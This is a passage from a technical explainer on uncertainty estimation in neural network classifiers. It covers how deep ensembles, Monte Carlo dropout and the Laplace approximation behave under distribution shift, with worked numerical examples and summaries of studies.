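| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | Ordinary dog | 0.95 for all five | 0.275 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | Dog with cat-like fur | 0.92, 0.77, 0.50, 0.23, 0.08 | 1.000 | 0.322 |
| 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | Dog with cat-like fur | 0.14, 0.11, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.433 | 0.010 |

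If the members rely on different features, they disagree and the ensemble's uncertainty rises. If they all rely mainly on texture, they call the dog a cat with an average confidence of 0.91, and mutual information barely changes.

The last case is plausible because the members share their data, design and training procedure. If texture is easier to learn than shape, it is easier for all of them. A new random start changes which solution a network reaches but does not remove a misleading shortcut from the data. Adding members gives a better estimate of the average over random starts, but that average may itself be confidently wrong. Similarly, if feature collapse makes every member discard whatever distinguishes an airplane from a dog, they will all classify an airplane as a dog.

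### Saturation far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input drives almost any ReLU network towards complete confidence in one class. The probabilities from each ensemble member end up so close to 0 or 1 that further scaling hardly changes them. Averaging them then amounts to counting votes, and the ensemble's entropy levels off. With two classes and five members, it settles at zero for a 5–0 vote, 0.722 bits for a 4–1 vote and 0.971 bits for a 3–2 vote.

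The next table shows two hypothetical ensembles with zero biases. For the original input, the logit gaps in the first ensemble are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so all five members favour the same class. The second ensemble has the same gaps, but with the signs of the last two reversed.

| Input multiplied by | Total, 5–0 vote (bits) | Mutual information, 5–0 vote | Total, 3–2 vote (bits) | Mutual information, 3–2 vote |
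|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.003 | 0.993 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.237 | 0.033 | 0.952 | 0.749 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

The two ensembles start with almost the same total uncertainty. As the input grows, one becomes completely certain and the other stays close to maximum uncertainty. In the first ensemble, mutual information rises slightly before falling to zero, so whether it rises or falls depends on how far the input has moved.

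This can be written as a general result. Let $v_k$ be the fraction of members that eventually vote for class $k$ as an input $x$ grows to $\alpha x$. Then

$$\bar p_k \to v_k, \qquad A \to 0, \qquad I \to H(v) \qquad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty .$$

The members' average entropy disappears because each member is certain, so all remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement among them. This result follows from applying Hein and colleagues' theorem to each member, so it needs the same assumptions, including inputs that can grow without limit. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) conclude more broadly that uncertainty estimates from ReLU classifiers do not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs.

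Ensembles still flag a distant input when their members disagree, but distance alone does not make them disagree. Adding members allows disagreement to be measured in finer steps, though an ensemble of any size can still vote unanimously.

Mutual information is also at most $\log_2 M$ bits for an ensemble of $M$ members. For five members this is 2.32 bits, which they reach if each predicts a different class with complete confidence. In a ten-class problem, total uncertainty can be as high as 3.32 bits, so an ensemble of five can reach that value only if its members are uncertain too.

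### Does disagreement add information?

An ensemble's uncertainty could rise under distribution shift because its members disagree more, because each member becomes less confident, or both. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested the common explanation that disagreement causes the rise and found little support for it.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. Like entropy, it is zero for a completely confident prediction and largest when all classes are equally probable. The ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

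$$U(\bar p) = \sum_k V_k + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) .$$

The first part is the variance between the networks' predictions, summed over classes, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. If shift itself caused disagreement, the variance should be higher on shifted inputs than on familiar ones even when the individual networks are equally uncertain.

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The shifted data included newly collected photographs of the same classes, photographs from another source, and artificially corrupted images. The variance among members' predictions was higher on average on the shifted data, as earlier studies had found. But when they compared inputs on which the individual networks were, on average, equally uncertain, the variance was nearly identical on familiar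 and shifted data. The differences were at most a few percentage points or were not statistically significant.

An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose variance is 0.01 on easy inputs and 0.15 on hard ones. If 10% of familiar inputs are hard, average variance is 0.024. If 50% of shifted inputs are hard, it is 0.08, more than three times as high. Yet easy and hard inputs each have the same variance in both datasets. Tracking variance would detect the shift, but so would tracking the average uncertainty of the single networks.

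Abe and colleagues also asked whether a larger single network could replace an ensemble. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). For any input, the ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly the variance between them:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathrm{Brier}(p_m) - \mathrm{Brier}(\bar p) = \sum_k V_k .$$

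Variance therefore measures how much averaging improves on a typical member. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks reached the same Brier score as a single wider network, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and the correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.77 on the new version.

The last test used 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. A network's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data quite well. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, even when they combined different network designs.

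The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title might suggest. Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble beats its own members, and they note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. Their shifted datasets contained only classes seen in training, so the results don't show whether disagreement responds specifically to new classes. They also showed that exact Bayesian inference gives higher variance on unfamiliar data, even after accounting for noise in the observations. The absence of this effect in ensembles is therefore a weakness in how they approximate the posterior, not an inevitable property of epistemic uncertainty.

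### El Niño forecasts in a warmer climate

Disagreement can rise even while the individual networks become more confident. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, found this in forecasts of El Niño, the warm phase of a cycle in the tropical Pacific. They divided the cycle into four classes from cold to warm. Each network used three months of ocean temperatures, ocean heat content and winds to predict the probability of each class for each of the next 24 months.

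McAfee and Barnes trained three ensembles of 100 networks each on climate simulations that run from 1850 to 2100, with continued greenhouse gas emissions in the later part. The first ensemble used the years 1850–1949, the second 1850–2024 and the third 1850–2098. They tested all three on separate simulations that covered the whole period. They removed the average warming from the inputs, so the distribution shift was mainly a change in how strongly the ocean and winds vary.

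Forecasts worsened from the early to the middle 21st century, and epistemic uncertainty, measured as the variance between networks, began to rise around 2040. It rose more in the two ensembles trained only on earlier years than in the one whose training data included the future climate. This is appropriate, since ensembles with less relevant data should be less certain.

By contrast, average entropy, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead but fell for those more than about ten months ahead. At those longer lead times, the networks became slightly more confident as their forecasts got worse. Mean entropy over all lead times hardly changed, so a monitor that used it would have missed the shift.

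The larger swings in the inputs may explain part of this. At long lead times, the networks are already very uncertain on familiar data, and stronger inputs could produce larger features and more confident predictions, as tripling the pixel values did for the dog photograph. McAfee and Barnes emphasise a more general reason, which is that average entropy is meant to estimate how unpredictable the outcome is, not how well the network has learned the new conditions.

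This result suggests that Abe and colleagues' finding does not apply to every task. If disagreement depended only on the members' average uncertainty, it should have fallen along with average entropy at long lead times, but it rose. The finding may apply mainly to tasks with little noise. Photographs in CIFAR-10 usually have a clear correct label, while the weather two years ahead is largely unpredictable. In the El Niño forecasts, average entropy and variance were moderately correlated at short lead times, where outcomes were more predictable, but the correlation disappeared and then reversed at longer ones.

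McAfee and Barnes also cite Wang and Wang (2025), who found that ensembles of overfitted networks have benefits that a single larger network lacks. They add that it is unclear whether these benefits remain when the networks are calibrated.

In the forecasts, higher epistemic uncertainty indicated harmful shift well but predicted the size of the errors poorly. It rose most at short lead times, while errors grew relatively more at lead times of five to ten months. Errors also grew most for forecasts that started in La Niña, the cold phase, although epistemic uncertainty rose by similar amounts for every starting phase.

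Averaging also had a drawback on familiar data. Each ensemble was more accurate than its best member, but its probabilities scored worse than that member's for forecasts up to three months ahead. The networks were already well calibrated, so averaging them made the ensemble underconfident. Temperature scaling largely corrected this.

### Cross-validation ensembles

Some ensembles that researchers call "deep ensembles" have members trained on different data. In five-fold cross-validation, developers divide the training set into five parts and train five networks, each on four of the parts. They usually do this to estimate accuracy, testing each network on the part left out of its training. They can also use the disagreement among the five networks as an uncertainty estimate, without training any more.

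*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 papers on medical image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of a scan. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those ten used cross-validation ensembles instead.

Members of a deep ensemble differ only through random starting weights and other randomness in training. In a five-fold ensemble, the members train on different data, because each scan is left out of exactly one member's training set. If only one scan shows a rare disease, four members learn from it and one does not. They may then disagree about a new patient with that disease because of how the developers divided the data, even if five networks trained on all the scans would agree.

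Kirscher and colleagues compared deep ensembles with cross-validation ensembles on MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina, using five members in each ensemble and otherwise identical settings. Segmentation accuracy was almost the same. On familiar data, the deep ensembles had a lower calibration error on all three datasets (0.167 against 0.193, 0.183 against 0.196, and 0.179 against 0.199). They were also slightly better at ranking scans by how badly the segmentation would fail. The cross-validation ensembles followed disagreement among human experts more closely on two of the three datasets.

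The shifted data consisted of four patients from another MRI site, 23 CT scans with cysts that altered the outline of the organ, and 95 retina photographs from another eye centre. Differences between the ensembles were generally modest on these data, and neither kind was consistently better. The MRI group had only four patients, so only a very large difference would have shown up clearly in it.

The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of shared data, because each deep ensemble member trained on all the scans and each cross-validation member on only 80% of them. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from having more data. This hardly matters when choosing between the two methods, because training each member on less data is part of cross-validation. It matters more when comparing uncertainty values across studies that use the same name for both methods.

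### Members that share a pretrained model

Training several large networks from scratch often takes too much compute, so developers start from one pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into features, and train only a small classifier on top. An ensemble of these classifiers takes little compute to train, but every member receives the same features, so feature collapse in the encoder affects all of them.

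Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this arrangement on satellite and aerial images. They kept 16 pretrained encoders frozen and trained linear probes (classifiers with a single linear layer) on the features. Each ensemble averaged five probes with different random seeds. They then added artificial clouds at five severity levels, covering from about 20% to 100% of the pixels.

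The single probes became badly overconfident. Their average accuracy across the encoders fell from 0.84 on clear images to 0.34 at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5. At severity 3, ECE averaged 0.400 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.241 for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Ensembles changed this only slightly. At severity 3, they reduced ECE for most encoders, typically by 0.01 to 0.03, but at severity 5 they increased it for at least six of the 16. For Prithvi, an encoder pretrained on satellite images, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.009 at severity 1 and by 0.026 at severity 3, but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. A reduction of 0.026 is small compared with errors of several tenths, so the probabilities remained unreliable even where ensembling helped.

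These ensembles are likely to add little, because training a linear probe with a penalty on large weights is a convex problem with only one best solution. Different random starts all lead towards that solution, whereas in a deep network they lead to different solutions. The five probes differ mainly because training is noisy or stops early. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend bootstrap samples for this kind of model, since random starts do not create enough variety.

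The harm at severe cloud cover may come from how the probes were trained rather than from averaging. Lehmann and colleagues trained the ensembles' probes with a different optimiser from the single baseline probe. Averaging cannot raise the negative log probability of the correct label above the members' average. For ConvNeXt-L, an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, the ensemble's value at severity 5 was 0.801 higher than the baseline's, so its members must have been worse than the baseline on average.

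Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over functions instead of a single one. The change roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Changing the classifier can make predictions less confident on shifted data, but here it also made them less confident on familiar data.

Members of a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) ensemble can differ more than linear probes can. LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed but trains small additional matrices inside the network's layers, so each member can develop somewhat different features. These matrices normally have no effect on the output at first, so every member begins as the same pretrained network. The members therefore lack the separate starting points that produced the varied solutions in Fort and colleagues' experiments, and they inherit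 any misleading features from pretraining.

Disagreement may also shrink as networks get larger, even without a shared encoder. If a large network behaves like the average of $n$ independent smaller ones, the variance between large networks is only $1/n$ of the variance between small ones. Total uncertainty can stay the same, but most of the uncertainty that counted as epistemic among the small networks now appears within each large network. Abe and colleagues' wide network, which improved on largely the same images as an ensemble, is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it. If the idea is right, low mutual information in an ensemble of large networks would not be evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low.

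## Monte Carlo dropout: variation from switching units off

Monte Carlo dropout makes all its predictions with one set of trained weights, so the predictions differ only in which units are switched off. How much the predictions vary depends on how strongly the units respond to an input and whether those units support the same class. An unfamiliar input can change either, but the method doesn't measure unfamiliarity itself.

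### Dropout in training and at test time

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit in the chosen layers to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate. It divides the outputs of the remaining units by $1-p$ to keep the layer's average effect on the next layer the same. Because any unit may be missing, the network learns not to depend heavily on a few of them.

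Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, so the network gives the same prediction every time it sees the same input. For MC dropout they leave it on, run each input through the network $M$ times with a new random choice of units to switch off, and average the $M$ sets of class probabilities. They compute entropy, mutual information and variance from the $M$ predictions as they would for an ensemble. This takes $M$ passes per input but only one round of training.

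### The argument that dropout samples from a posterior

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that these passes are approximate samples from a posterior. The argument has four steps:

1. The exact posterior over a network's weights is too expensive to compute, so choose a simpler family of distributions and look for the member closest to it.
2. Build this family by taking a matrix of weights and setting random columns to zero. This has the same effect as switching off the units that feed those columns.
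3. Write down the distance to be minimised (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It has one term for how well the randomly thinned networks fit the data and another that keeps the weights close to the prior.
4. Estimate the first term with one random set of missing units per training example, and approximate the second by a penalty on squared weights. The result is the ordinary loss for training with dropout and weight decay.

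Training a network this way therefore already fits the approximate posterior. Strictly, this is an approximation to the posterior of a deep (layered) Gaussian process. The argument also determines the strength of the weight decay, $\lambda = (1-p)\,l^2/(2N\tau)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $l$ describes the prior and $\tau$ is the assumed precision of the observations.

Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the idea by training networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and extrapolating beyond the training period. With dropout off, a ReLU network confidently predicted an implausible value far from the data. MC dropout did not improve the prediction, but the spread between passes widened with distance from the data, much as a Gaussian process's uncertainty did. In a network with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, the spread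 stayed bounded.

They also trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it a "1" rotated in twelve steps. Its prediction changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. Around the middle of the rotation, the logits of the leading classes overlapped across 100 passes, and the probability of a class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

These were illustrations, with no measure of how well the spread predicted errors. The digit network also used dropout only before its last layer, but the equivalence in Gal and Ghahramani's appendix assumes dropout before every layer of weights.

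### What determines the spread

The variance has a simple formula when dropout acts only on the last layer's inputs. Take a two-class network with a single logit $\ell$, so that the probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. Unit $i$ contributes $c_i$ to the logit, its activation times its weight. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the unit stays on and 0 if dropout removes it. One pass gives

$$\ell = b + \sum_i \frac{r_i}{1-p}\,c_i .$$

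Each $r_i$ has mean $1-p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, and the units drop out independently. The mean logit is therefore $b+\sum_i c_i$, the same as with dropout off, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \sum_i \frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2}\,c_i^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2 .$$

Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.04, the bias is zero and $p = 0.5$. The logit then has a mean of 4, a variance of $100 \times 0.04^2 = 0.16$ and a standard deviation of 0.4. The table shows what happens when an input halves or doubles every activation.

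| Activations | Logit (mean ± standard deviation) | Probability one standard deviation either side | Standard deviation of probability | Total (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy with dropout off (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 2 ± 0.2 | 0.858 to 0.900 | 0.021 | 0.532 | 0.0030 | 0.527 |
| Original | 4 ± 0.4 | 0.973 to 0.988 | 0.008 | 0.138 | 0.0022 | 0.130 |
| Doubled | 8 ± 0.8 | 0.9993 to 0.9998 | 0.0004 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

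Halving the activations halves the spread of the logit but nearly triples the spread of the probability. The curve that turns logits into probabilities is steep near a logit of zero and almost flat far from it, so a small variation around a logit of 2 changes the probability more than a larger variation around 4. Doubling the activations shrinks the spread of the probability almost to zero.

Dropout's uncertainty therefore depends on the size of the activations. It rises when an unfamiliar image weakens the features, as the new classes did in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, and falls when the image strengthens them.

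The last column shows that dropout accounts for little of the rise in entropy. With dropout off, entropy still rises from 0.130 to 0.527 bits when the activations halve. Running 100 or so passes with dropout on adds less than 0.01 bits in any row.

The formula also explains why the carbon dioxide demonstration doesn't carry over to classifiers. A regression network outputs the predicted value directly, so a spread that grows with the activations appears in its predictions. A classifier's softmax compresses the same spread into a tiny range of probabilities whenever the mean logit grows with it.

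The example makes the simplifying assumption that all units support the same class equally. If 60 units each add 0.2 and 40 each subtract 0.2, the mean logit is still 4, but the standard deviation is 2, five times as large. Logits within one standard deviation of the mean then give probabilities from 0.881 to 0.998. An unfamiliar input that activates conflicting features can therefore raise dropout's uncertainty even if the mean logit doesn't change, but so can a familiar input that is ambiguous.

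Real shifts also don't scale every activation by the same factor. When dropout acts in earlier layers too, the features change from pass to pass, so the simple sum no longer gives the variance. Scaling up a conflicted input still leads to the kind of vote described for ensembles. If the mean is two standard deviations from zero, about 2% of passes predict the other class however large the activations become, and total uncertainty levels off near 0.16 bits.

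### Does the spread shrink with more data?

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. Starting from a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.139 after 5 heads in 10 flips and 0.016 after 500 heads in 1,000 flips. In 2016 Ian Osband objected that dropout at a fixed rate need not narrow in this way, because the rate determines much of the spread and does not depend on the data.

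Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later gave a short proof for duplicated data, a case they concede is somewhat contrived. Duplicating every training example leaves the average loss unchanged for any given weights. The same weights therefore minimise it, and with the same dropout rate the distribution of predictions is also the same. The result is the same even if the dataset is repeated a thousand times. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) describes this problem as a failure to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since only the epistemic part should shrink as data is added.

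The proof keeps the penalty on the weights fixed, while Gal and Ghahramani's formula for $\lambda$ makes it weaker as $N$ grows. This is a fair technical objection to the proof, but it doesn't help much, because a weaker penalty allows larger weights, which increase the spread at a fixed dropout rate.

A better reply is to let the rate fall. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) agree that the rate must approach zero as data accumulate, and they learn it during training. An on/off choice has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a random number that is usually close to 0 or 1 and varies smoothly with the rate. They also add a term to the loss that pushes each layer's rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger layers. The loss divides this term by $N$, the number of training examples, so the term dominates and keeps the rate high when there is little data. As data are added,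 the term weakens and fitting the examples drives the rate down.

On data from a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell too. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, but those in the later layers changed relatively little. Accuracy was 98.6%, the same as with hand-tuned rates.

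Learned dropout rates are especially useful when the data keep changing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) uses them because an agent that learns by trial and error has no fixed validation set for tuning the rate.

None of this makes the spread respond to an unfamiliar input, though, because a learned rate is one number per layer that applies to every input. It can match the overall level of uncertainty to the amount of training data, but only the activations can make uncertainty higher for one patient than for another.

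### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Training data often have gaps, such as the time between two seasons of measurements. Epistemic uncertainty should rise in these gaps, but Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that dropout cannot make it rise there in one kind of network.

The result covers fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, when dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The variance of the output is then a sum of squared activations with fixed positive weights, as in the formula above. Each hidden unit computes $\max(0, a_i(x))$, where $a_i(x)$ is linear in $x$ plus a constant. The square of this activation is zero on one side of a boundary and curves upwards on the other, so it is convex. The variance is a positively weighted sum of these squares, so it is convex too.

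Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can't exceed 0.1 anywhere on the straight line between them. This limit holds for every possible setting of the weights, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't remove it.

Foong and colleagues then tested whether the network model itself caused the problem. On a small dataset with two clusters, they compared dropout with two close approximations to exact Bayesian inference. Those two methods were markedly less certain between the clusters than at them, while dropout was as confident there as near the data. The problem therefore came from dropout's approximation rather than from the model.

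The theoretical limit does not apply to deeper networks. With two hidden layers and enough units, a dropout network can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance over a bounded region as closely as desired, whatever the dropout rate. This result does not hold if dropout is also applied to the inputs. But the proof only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

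In the experiments, dropout's standard deviation between the clusters was often about a tenth of the reference's, and adding layers did not fix this. Foong and colleagues also started from parameters that already gave the right uncertainty between the clusters. Continued training removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the training objective is at least part of the cause.

They also tested the practical effect on a dataset about ship engines with 14 input variables. Starting from five labelled examples, each method selected the example with the highest variance to be labelled next, 50 times. With one hidden layer, dropout ended with an error of 0.69, against 0.22 with random selection. With three hidden layers, selecting by variance helped slightly (0.38 against 0.43). The reference Gaussian process cut its error from 0.12 to 0.04 with one layer and by a similar factor with more. Dropout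 kept selecting examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily because its uncertainty there did not fall, which is the problem Osband had raised.

The theorem concerns a regression output, so applying it to a classifier means looking at the logits. If dropout acts only on the last layer, the variance of a logit is convex in that layer's features, however deep the network below is. Suppose a classifier trained on scans from two machines is given scans from a third, whose features lie on the line between theirs. The logit's variance for the third machine can't exceed the larger of its variances for the first two.

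The probabilities are less constrained. Total uncertainty and the spread of the probability can both be high halfway between a cluster of dogs and a cluster of cats, where the logit is close to zero, but they may not rise halfway between two clusters of dogs.

### Is it Bayesian?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. Their main objection is to the distribution it samples from. Randomly keeping or zeroing each of $P$ weights in the trained network gives at most $2^P$ different networks. In a regression example with 10 weights, the model that had generated the data was not among the 1,024 possible models, so dropout gave it zero probability. Gaussian approximations to the posterior gave it a positive density.

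Gal and Ghahramani list the many separate peaks of dropout's distribution over the weights as one of its features. Le Folgoc and colleagues point out that these peaks appear even when the true posterior has only one. Dropout creates them by setting weights to zero, so their positions don't depend on what remains uncertain given the data.

Another suggested interpretation is that dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero. Under this interpretation, dropout finds a single best value for each weight and samples which weights are zero from that prior, without fitting that choice to the data.

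The point about zero probability is weaker than it sounds, because a deep ensemble is also a finite set of networks that almost certainly leaves out the true one, and it can still be useful. The complaint about the zeros matters more here, because if the data don't influence which units are dropped, there is no general reason to expect the passes to disagree where there are no training data. Learned dropout rates weaken this complaint a little, since the data then affect how often units are dropped in each layer.

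The Bayesian label matters because it leads people to expect that uncertainty will grow away from the training data. Foong and colleagues leave open how much of such methods' practical success comes from resembling exact inference. A classifier in use therefore still needs its uncertainty tested on shifted data, even if its method is called Bayesian.

### Choices that change the answer

The usual criticism, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), is that small dropout rates make the spread of predictions collapse and large ones make the predictions worse. That study learns the rates of its 25 dropout layers instead of tuning them by hand. More often, according to *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021), researchers pick a rate arbitrarily, frequently 0.5, or search a grid of values.

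A grid search can find several dropout rates that give equal accuracy but quite different epistemic uncertainty. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the astronomers chose 12.5%. With the same activations, the variance formula gives a standard deviation 1.6 times as large at 18% as at 8%.

Training can offset some of this. In the carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 differed at first but had almost the same uncertainty by the end of training. If the rate changes only at test time, the weights can't adjust to it.

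Applying dropout just before the last layer alone leaves the features fixed, so it can't undo feature collapse. Dropout in earlier layers varies the features and might separate an airplane from a dog when a single pass gives them similar features. But when Gal and colleagues learned the dropout rates for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, the first and middle layers ended up with almost no dropout, while the second and last layers kept more. The early layers also lost their dropout on handwritten digits. The rates that suit the training data may therefore remove variation that could have exposed an unfamiliar input.

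More passes give a more precise estimate of the spread, but they can't make up for a spread that doesn't change under the shift. If the outputs are roughly normal, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24% with 10 passes, 10% with 50 and 2% with 1,000. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their figures and considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Variance computed with $1/M$, as defined earlier, is also slightly biased. On average, it is 10% too low with 10 passes and 2% too low with 50.

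**Training with dropout.** The posterior argument applies only to networks trained with dropout. Units can also be switched off in a network trained without it, but the spread may then be very different. A mean logit of 4 could come from 100 units that add 0.04 each or from 4 units that add 1 each. At $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.4 in the first case and 2 in the second. Training with dropout favours the first arrangement. With squared error, for instance, the average loss over random masks is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions, so spreading the evidence over many units lowers the loss. A low spread on familiar data is therefore partly a product of this training and need not mean that the data left little uncertainty about the answer.

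### Recent tests of dropout alone

In the most direct recent test, dropout's uncertainty showed almost no response to missing data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a known curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap in the middle of the training range. They compared a dropout network with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network that samples from the posterior far more accurately. The other two methods became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the spread of dropout's predictions stayed nearly constant and was sometimes lower there than at the training points.

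The pattern held for four random starts and also in two dimensions, where the training data surrounded a region with no data. Dropout made large errors inside that region, but its variance was the same as outside.

Their network had two hidden layers, so Foong and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a rise in uncertainty in the gap. The result agrees with Foong and colleagues' experiments, in which training failed to produce such a rise. It also seems to contradict the carbon dioxide demonstration, but that network had 1,024 units per layer rather than 32 and extrapolated further from its data. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before rejecting the method outright.

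Combining dropout networks from different random starts restored the rise in uncertainty, because their average predictions differed most where data were scarce. A deep ensemble works the same way and takes as much compute. The combined uncertainty was closer to that of the Bayesian methods when the networks had been trained without dropout.

These were regression problems, which have no softmax to turn weaker activations into higher entropy. Dropout does become less certain in some classification tests, such as Hofman and colleagues' comparison on photographs of new classes.

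Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained classifiers on nine shapes of galaxy and tested them on about 15,000 images from four other groups, including mergers and irregular galaxies. An ordinary classifier gave the new types only slightly higher entropy on average, and their entropies overlapped heavily with those of the familiar types. Replacing the logits with distances to a learned centre for each class separated familiar and new types better. Adding dropout with 50 passes to this version preserved the separation.

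Prakash and colleagues never combined dropout with the ordinary classifier, so we can't tell what dropout would have done for it. ECE was 0.0095 for the ordinary classifier, 0.0026 with distances alone and 0.0033 with distances and dropout. On these figures, the distances improved calibration and adding dropout made it slightly worse, although Prakash and colleagues credit dropout with a further improvement.

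## Laplace approximation: a Gaussian around the trained weights

The Laplace approximation estimates how far a trained network's weights can change before the network fits its training data noticeably worse, then averages predictions over weights within that range. An input far from the training data raises uncertainty only if its prediction depends on weights that the training data constrain loosely.

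### The procedure

David MacKay applied Laplace's 18th-century approximation to neural networks in 1992. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe its modern form, which comes down to five steps:

1. Train the network as usual. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log probability of the correct labels plus a penalty on squared weights. Call the trained weights $\theta^*$.
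2. Measure the curvature of the label term at $\theta^*$. This is a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move.
3. Add the prior. The penalty on squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Its precision $\tau$, which is one divided by its variance, goes onto every diagonal entry of $H$.
4. Invert the sum to get a covariance matrix, $\Sigma = (H + \tau I)^{-1}$.
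5. Predict by averaging over weights distributed as $\mathcal{N}(\theta^*, \Sigma)$.

The Gaussian arises because the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$. The slope of the loss is zero at its minimum, so nearby

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) + \tfrac12 (\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}(H+\tau I)(\theta-\theta^*) ,$$

and the exponential of minus this expression is a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$.

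Suppose the data give one weight a curvature of 99 and the prior precision is 1. The weight's variance is then $1/(99+1) = 0.01$. A weight that never affects the outputs on the training data has zero curvature, so its variance is 1, the same as under the prior.

Developers apply the Laplace approximation after ordinary training, which is why *laplax* (2025), a software package for the method, calls it "post-hoc". They can add it to a network they have downloaded. But the Gaussian describes only one peak of the posterior, whereas the members of a deep ensemble reach several.

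For the last layer of a two-class network, the curvature has a simple form. If training input $n$ has features $z_n$ and the network gives it a probability $p_n$ for the first class, then

$$H = \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, z_n z_n^{\top} .$$

Each training input adds curvature only along its own features. It adds less when the predicted probability $p$ is near 0 or 1, since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.018 at $p = 0.982$. If the predicted probabilities are very close to 0 or 1 for all training examples, the data contribute little curvature and the prior determines most of the variance.

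### Full, Kronecker-factored and last-layer versions

The full curvature matrix of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, too many to store and invert. The exact curvature can also be negative in some directions, which would make the variance meaningless. Developers therefore usually start with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and then simplify it.

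The simplification that takes the least computation keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix and treats every weight as independent. Daxberger and colleagues found that this works much worse than Kronecker factoring, which Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues applied to the Laplace approximation in 2018. Kronecker factoring treats the layers as independent but keeps the correlations between weights within a layer. It assumes that the curvature for a pair of weights is the product of two numbers, one for the weights' inputs and one for their outputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs has 5,120 weights, so its full matrix would have about 26 million entries. The two smaller matrices that hold the input and output numbers have about 262,000 entries in total.

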